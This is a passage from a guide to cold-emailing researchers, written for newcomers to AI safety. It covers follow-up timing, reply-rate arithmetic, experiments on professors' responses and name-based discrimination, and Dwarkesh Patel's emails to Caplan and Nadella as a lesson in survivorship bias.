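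The revised email also leaves out the praise, since "groundbreaking" could describe any team. The 58% figure is more likely to hold Tomas's attention, because guessing would give about 50% if half the statements were true. Priya asks what he saw rather than claiming that his method is broken. The 20 errors replace three attachments that he would have had little reason to open, and they let him judge whether the drop is real without running her code.

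Priya had to do the replication before she could write the second email, so just editing the first wouldn't have been enough. Someone who hasn't done any experiments yet can still read a paper closely and ask a good question about it, but shouldn't claim to have replicated it.

### Following up

An unanswered email may have got buried, so a polite reminder is normal. The professor who wrote about PhD emails suggests waiting about a week. The University of Illinois tells its undergraduates to wait three to five business days and reply in the same thread, so the professor can see the original message.

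Opinions differ on how often to follow up. Zershaaneh's advisers say it's usually fine to follow up once, but not to keep chasing after that. In the MIT Communication Lab survey, everyone who answered the question accepted a follow-up. The managers and graduate students were fine with more than one, while most people in early or mid-career wanted only one. Since nearly everyone accepts one reminder, there is little reason to risk a second.

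Nanda tends either to answer an email immediately or never look at it again, so a reminder gives someone like him a second chance to reply. It should be shorter than the first email and repeat the question in one sentence. If that gets no answer either, the sender can try another author of the same paper. An undergraduate who wanted a place in a lab can ask again next semester, when the group may have room. PhD applicants have less time and should send the first email at least six to eight weeks before the application deadline.

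## What happens after sending: reply rates and the case of Dwarkesh Patel

Vinitsky estimates that about 10% of his cold emails got a reply early in his career, and about 25% do now that he is better established. He doesn't seem to have kept count, but his estimates give a newcomer some idea of how many emails it may take to get a reply.

If every email has the same chance p of a reply, and replies are independent, the chance of at least one reply to n emails is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where (1 − p)^n is the chance that nobody replies. At a 10% reply rate, the chance that none of ten people reply is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one reply is about 65%.

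| Chance of success per email | 5 emails | 10 emails | 20 emails | Emails needed for about a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 114 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 22 |
| 25% | 76% | 94% | over 99% | 8 |

The formula overestimates the chance of a reply for someone who sends the same weak email to everyone, because whatever put off the first recipient will probably put off the others too. Suppose half of all senders have an email that 20% of recipients answer, and the other half have one that nobody answers. The average reply rate is still 10%, but only 45% of senders will have a reply after ten emails. After 22 emails, just under 50% will have one, compared with the 90% the formula gives.

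In this example, someone who has written to ten people and heard nothing has a 90% chance of being in the group with the hopeless email. Real emails don't divide so neatly, but it makes sense to send a few at a time and ask a friend to read the email if nobody answers. Few people could write 22 good emails at once, since Priya's replication alone might take her a couple of weeks.

### Two experiments on professors

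Researchers have measured reply rates by sending professors emails from fictional students. In *What Happens Before?* (2015), Milkman, Akinola and Chugh analysed an experiment from spring 2010 in which they emailed 6,548 professors at 259 American universities. Each professor got one email from a prospective doctoral student asking for ten minutes to discuss the professor's work and any chance to get involved in it. The emails differed only in the student's name and whether the student wanted to meet that day or the following Monday.

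Within a week, 67% of the professors had replied, and nearly all of those were willing to help in some way, even if they couldn't make the date. Of the replies, 95% came within 48 hours, so a sender who has heard nothing after two or three working days probably won't hear anything without a reminder. The experiment didn't test reminders.

The reply rate is surprisingly high for an email that ignored most of the advice on how to write one. The student expressed "considerable interest in your research" without mentioning any specific work, and gave no evidence of ability. But the request was small and clear, and meeting prospective doctoral students is part of a professor's job.

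A later experiment found a lower reply rate. In *The effect of trainee career intentions on mentor’s interest in the trainee*, Smirnova, Shannon and Teplitskiy (2025) wrote to 2,442 researchers in microbiology and immunology in December 2022. They wrote as a fictional student who was finishing a bachelor's degree with excellent grades and two years of research experience. They tested whether researchers would respond less to a student who planned to work in industry, and found no clear difference.

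Of the 2,202 emails that didn't bounce, tracking software recorded 1,398 as opened, and 805 of those got a reply. Smirnova and colleagues use the reply rate for opened emails, 58%, because a recipient has to open the email to see the student's career plans. Of all delivered emails, 37% got a reply, which is the better figure for someone deciding how many to send.

They also read a random fifth of the replies, 162 in all. In 87 of these, or 54%, the researcher agreed to talk. Some of the other researchers asked for more information, such as a CV, and some declined, often because they weren't recruiting. If the sample is typical, about one in five delivered emails got a reply agreeing to talk.

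A conversation probably won't lead to a research position. If one conversation in ten did, which is only a guess, each email would have about a 2% chance of producing a position, and the student would need to send 114 emails for a 90% chance of getting one (first row of the table). Someone who mainly wants a position should also apply to programmes.

The experiments gave conflicting results on whether junior professors are more likely to reply. In 2010, assistant professors, the most junior rank, answered about five percentage points more often than full professors and were about ten points more likely to agree to a meeting. But among the life scientists who opened Jamie's email, the reply rate rose by about four points for every ten years since their first publication.

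Neither result is much help in judging Nanda's advice to write to first authors and new team members, because the recipients in both experiments were established enough to supervise students. Even the junior ones were more senior than many of the people he has in mind. There is slightly more support for avoiding the most famous places, since life scientists at higher-ranked universities replied a little less often, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

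### The sender's name

The 2010 experiment tested for discrimination. The students had names that most people associate with a particular gender and ethnic group, such as Brad Anderson, Keisha Thomas or Raj Singh. When students asked to meet the following Monday, professors answered 74% of emails from white men and 64% of emails from everyone else. They agreed to meet 48% of the white men and 38% of the others.

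For same-day meetings, the reply rates were almost equal, at 69% and 67%. One possible explanation is that professors mainly check whether they have time when the meeting is today, but think more about whether the student is worth meeting when it is next week, which leaves more room for stereotypes. Asking for a same-day meeting wouldn't help much, because women and minority students got slightly more replies that way but no more meetings. The gap closed largely because white men did worse.

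In engineering and computer science, the closest fields to technical AI safety, the gap for next-week meetings was about 11 points. It was widest for men with Indian or Chinese names, at 17 to 18 points. For white women it was about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance in that sample. Across all subjects, Milkman and colleagues found a gap of 11 points at private universities and less than 4 at public ones.

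They had expected less discrimination in fields and universities with more women and minority academics, but found no such pattern. Writing to a professor of the same ethnic group didn't reliably help either, except for Chinese students. So senders can't easily avoid the problem by choosing different recipients.

The gap can reverse in other settings. In *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) sent 80,000 emails from fictional entrepreneurs to 28,000 investors, and women got interested replies at a 9% higher rate than men pitching identical projects. The size of any gap among AI safety researchers is therefore uncertain. Vinitsky acknowledges that people with names like his get better responses and says he doesn't know what to do about it. Women and minority senders have at least one reason, then, not to assume that silence means their email was bad.

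### Applying the numbers to AI safety

A newcomer to AI safety research should probably expect a lower reply rate than either experiment found. Many researchers in the field work at companies or nonprofits, where they have no PhD positions to fill and less reason to talk to students. Both experiments also predate the flood of AI-generated requests that Blekhman complains about. Smirnova and colleagues sent their emails only two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

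A careful email might still get more replies than the ones in the experiments. Neither fictional student had tried to replicate the recipient's results, and both asked for a meeting instead of a quick answer. It is hard to say how much difference this makes, so Vinitsky's early 10% reply rate is a sensible figure to plan with.

### Patel's emails to Caplan, Cowen and Nadella

Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast known for long interviews with AI researchers and heads of technology companies. The podcast began with a cold email to Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan's *My Dwarkesh Story* recounts this mostly by quoting a New York Times profile of Patel.

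In 2020 Patel was a 19-year-old student at the University of Texas at Austin, bored with online classes during the pandemic. He wrote to Caplan about how three of Caplan's books had changed his views on immigration, education and how many children to have. Caplan wrote back encouragingly. Patel asked to interview him for a podcast only after another friendly exchange.

In Patel's own version, told in Mercury's *The future belongs to those who prepare like Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), he had been reading *The Case Against Education* and wrote to Caplan to say that he loved it. He was surprised to get a reply and decided to try asking for an interview. Caplan assumed that the podcast already existed, but it didn't have a name yet. Patel then spent a week reading everything that might be relevant. The two versions differ on whether he wrote about one book or three, but in both he asked for the interview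 only after Caplan replied.

Patel's early interview with Tyler Cowen, a better-known economist at Caplan's university, came through a warm introduction, although it is sometimes counted as another success for cold emailing. Caplan says he introduced Patel to Cowen and other George Mason economists. Patel agrees, telling Mercury that Caplan enjoyed his own interview so much that he recommended the podcast to Cowen. Patel earned that introduction with the work he did after the cold email. *Dwarkesh!*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also supports the profile's account of these early connections.

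Patel prepared just as carefully for his interview with Cowen, which he published as *Tyler Cowen*. He asks why one of Cowen's books argues for continuous economic growth while another describes history as cyclical, and he brings up a lecture that Cowen barely remembers giving. Questions like these give an expert good reason to recommend the person asking them.

Other help came through people Patel hadn't emailed. Anil Varanasi, a technology entrepreneur and former student of Caplan's, contacted him when he had published only one podcast episode and a couple of blog posts. Varanasi asked what it would cost to keep going for six months, and sent him $10,000. Cowen later gave him a grant. Caplan also happened to spend a couple of months in Austin, where he and Patel had lunch nearly every day, an opportunity that a student in another city might not have had after sending the same email.

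Patel was in a very different position by the time he wrote to Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, in January 2025. He had noticed that Nadella subscribed to his newsletter. According to New India Abroad's *SF-based podcaster Dwarkesh lands Satya Nadella interview*, he sent a short invitation at 3:25 on a Saturday afternoon, naming Mark Zuckerberg, Tony Blair and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever as previous guests. Nadella accepted at 3:39, adding that the podcast was "super".

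Patel posted the exchange online with the advice "Kids, don't underestimate the power of a cold email." The two don't seem to have been in contact before, but Nadella already knew and liked Patel's work. The message was short and had a clear request, as Schaeffer and Nanda recommend. A student who copied it but had no such subscriber or famous guests would be much less likely to get a reply in 14 minutes, or at all. The email to Caplan is a better example for a newcomer, because Patel had no reputation when he sent it.

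### What a newcomer can learn from Patel

Even the email to Caplan is an imperfect guide to finding a mentor, because Patel wanted a podcast guest. The Cowen interview lasted 47 minutes, and interviews let authors tell new readers about their books. A mentor gives up far more time and is much less certain to get anything back. The case does fit the advice to start small, since Patel asked for nothing at first and then for a single conversation.

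Patel also chose an unusually approachable recipient. Caplan encourages strangers to introduce themselves when they see him in public, and says making friends this way has worked out very well for him. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Patel, they discussed why Caplan is "such an easy get", meaning a guest who readily says yes. An economist who dislikes email might have responded very differently. Newcomers can look for signs that a researcher is approachable, such as a line on their website inviting questions.

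It is also unclear how much the email mattered. Caplan thinks Patel would probably have done just as well without him, though he allows that he may have made the difference. The podcast didn't take off immediately. In *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update*, Patel recalls being "2 months away from quitting the podcast for 2 years" and planning to start a company instead. Varanasi told him, half joking, that he counted the $10,000 among his own biggest regrets because it had kept Patel from something more ambitious. Few people would now be interested in whom Patel had emailed as a student if he had quit then.

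Judging cold emails by Patel's success alone is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a method only by the people for whom it worked. Suppose 1,000 students email authors they admire, 100 get a reply and one becomes famous. Newspapers will write about the famous one, and their articles would be much the same if 10,000 students had sent emails. Patel's story shows that an unknown student can get a reply and benefit greatly from it, but other students can't use it to estimate their own chances.

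Patel says that many great people now ask to come on his podcast and that he usually says no, because he picks guests based on whether he would learn a lot from two weeks of preparing to interview them. A rejection from him is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a person's email or work. A researcher with room for one more student has to turn down good people for similar reasons.

Vinitsky's experience is closer to what a newcomer to research wants. He credits cold emails, directly or indirectly, with almost every good opportunity in his research career. Some emails led to collaborations and a few to internship offers. Survivorship bias affects his account too, since people who sent similar emails and left research are less likely to write guides to cold-emailing. Blekhman reports that he found nearly all his postdocs through cold emails, but he doesn't say how many people wrote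 to him and weren't hired.

Vinitsky says nine out of ten people he emailed didn't reply, and he built a career anyway. He tells newcomers not to worry about being ignored, because a recipient who doesn't answer will forget the email unless the sender was rude or got angry about the silence. If he is right, a sender who gets no answer loses little more than the time spent writing the email.
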